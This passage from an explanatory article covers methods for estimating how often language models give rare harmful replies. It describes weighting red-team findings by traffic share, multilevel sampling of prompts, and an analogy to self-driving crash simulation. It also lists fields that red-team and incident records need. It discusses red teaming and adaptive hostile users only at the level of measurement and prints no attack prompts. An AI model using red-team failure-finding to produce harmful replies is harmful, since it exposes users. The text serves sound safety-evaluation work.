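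Angell and colleagues contrast their work with that of Wu and Hilton (2024), who had earlier estimated the chance that a request drawn from a given population would trigger a particular output, with the model always giving its most likely reply. Wu and Hilton therefore dealt with rare requests and Angell and colleagues with rare replies. An everyday failure rate needs both:

overall rate = sum over all requests of (the request's share of traffic × the chance of a harmful reply to it).

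The failure rate for each request isn't enough to tell which requests cause the most failures, because that also depends on how often users send them. If users send one request 100,000 times a day and the model fails on it once in 10,000 tries, there will be about 10 failures a day. A request that fails half the time but is sent only twice a day will cause about one.

Making the unsafe copy requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use the method on ChatGPT or Claude. The grader can also be wrong, and the researchers tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They suggest building a model of how ordinary people write prompts, which would approximate the missing traffic shares, and estimating failure rates from it.

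Later methods remove some of these limits. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) needs no unsafe copy. It samples from the original model and shifts effort towards the most informative partial replies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which test questions a model is likely to get wrong and samples those more often. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Ordinary random sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions to reach that precision. But the result is an error rate on a benchmark's questions, not on users' questions.

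*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* points out that automated red teaming finds failures but doesn't show how likely they are, because it moves towards whatever prompts work. The researchers instead define a random way of generating prompts and approach the failure in stages, a technique from engineering. They might find the prompts with the worst 10% of results, generate more prompts like those, find the worst 10% of the new prompts, and so on. If a fifth of the prompts cause the failure after three such steps, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 queries and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals.

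So far the researchers have used it only for replies that are far too long or repetitive. They also say that the probabilities do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment, because their prompts come from a formula and not from users. The probabilities can be used to compare how prone two models are to a failure under identical conditions.

### The precedent in self-driving tests

Engineers who test self-driving cars have used the same correction for years. Serious crashes are so rare that a test fleet could drive for a very long time without one. So engineers simulate traffic in which other drivers behave dangerously much more often than they really do, and weight each crash by how likely its circumstances would be on a real road.

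Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles in real traffic, and that engineers make this happen once every 10 miles in the simulator. If the self-driving car has 20 crashes in 100,000 simulated miles, the raw rate is one crash per 5,000 miles. Each crash counts for only a thousandth, though, because cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the simulator. The corrected rate is one crash per 5 million miles. (These figures are invented.)

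The simulated cut-ins play the same role as red teaming, and the correction depends on knowing how often cut-ins happen on real roads. Anyone with cameras or sensors can measure that by recording ordinary traffic, but only an AI developer can see its users' conversations, apart from collections like WildChat. The simulator also misses crashes whose causes its designers left out, just as a sample of risky conversations misses failures in conversations that looked safe.

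Drivers also rarely cut in front of a self-driving car to make it crash. But hostile chatbot users change their methods when a defence starts working, so last month's traffic shares may be a poor guide to next month's attacks. The correction should therefore be more reliable for failures that happen to ordinary users than for deliberate misuse.

### What a record needs

Most red-team and incident records lack the details needed for these calculations. Anyone who wants to estimate a rate later needs at least five of them:

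| Field | Why the calculation needs it |
|---|---|
| Source | Shows whether the record came from a red team, an incident report, a random sample of traffic or an oversampled group, so that nobody adds them together |
| Number of attempts or conversations checked | Provides the denominator, including the attempts that failed |
| Model version, with its standing instructions | Prevents failures of an old version from counting against a new one |
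| Grader and cutoff, with known error rates | Allows a correction for false alarms and missed failures |
| Share of traffic, or each conversation's chance of selection | Provides the weight |

The last field can be stored in more detail. Pinterest records each selected post's views by country and by part of the site, so staff can later calculate a rate for one country without drawing a new sample. A developer could do the same for languages, or for users of a particular product.

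An editor who creates an incident record from a newspaper story can usually fill in only the source and sometimes the model. If the record also includes the kind of request that led to the harm, a developer can search its traffic for similar requests and measure how often they lead to unsafe behaviour.

The share of traffic that is hostile is the figure outsiders need most and are least likely to get. Pinterest keeps its actual rates for sensitive subjects confidential and publishes only relative changes, along with a simulation that lets others check the method. AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy, since publishing the hostile share could alarm customers or invite comparisons with competitors. But they could publish a range for each kind of harm, along with their definition of "hostile", without releasing any conversations.
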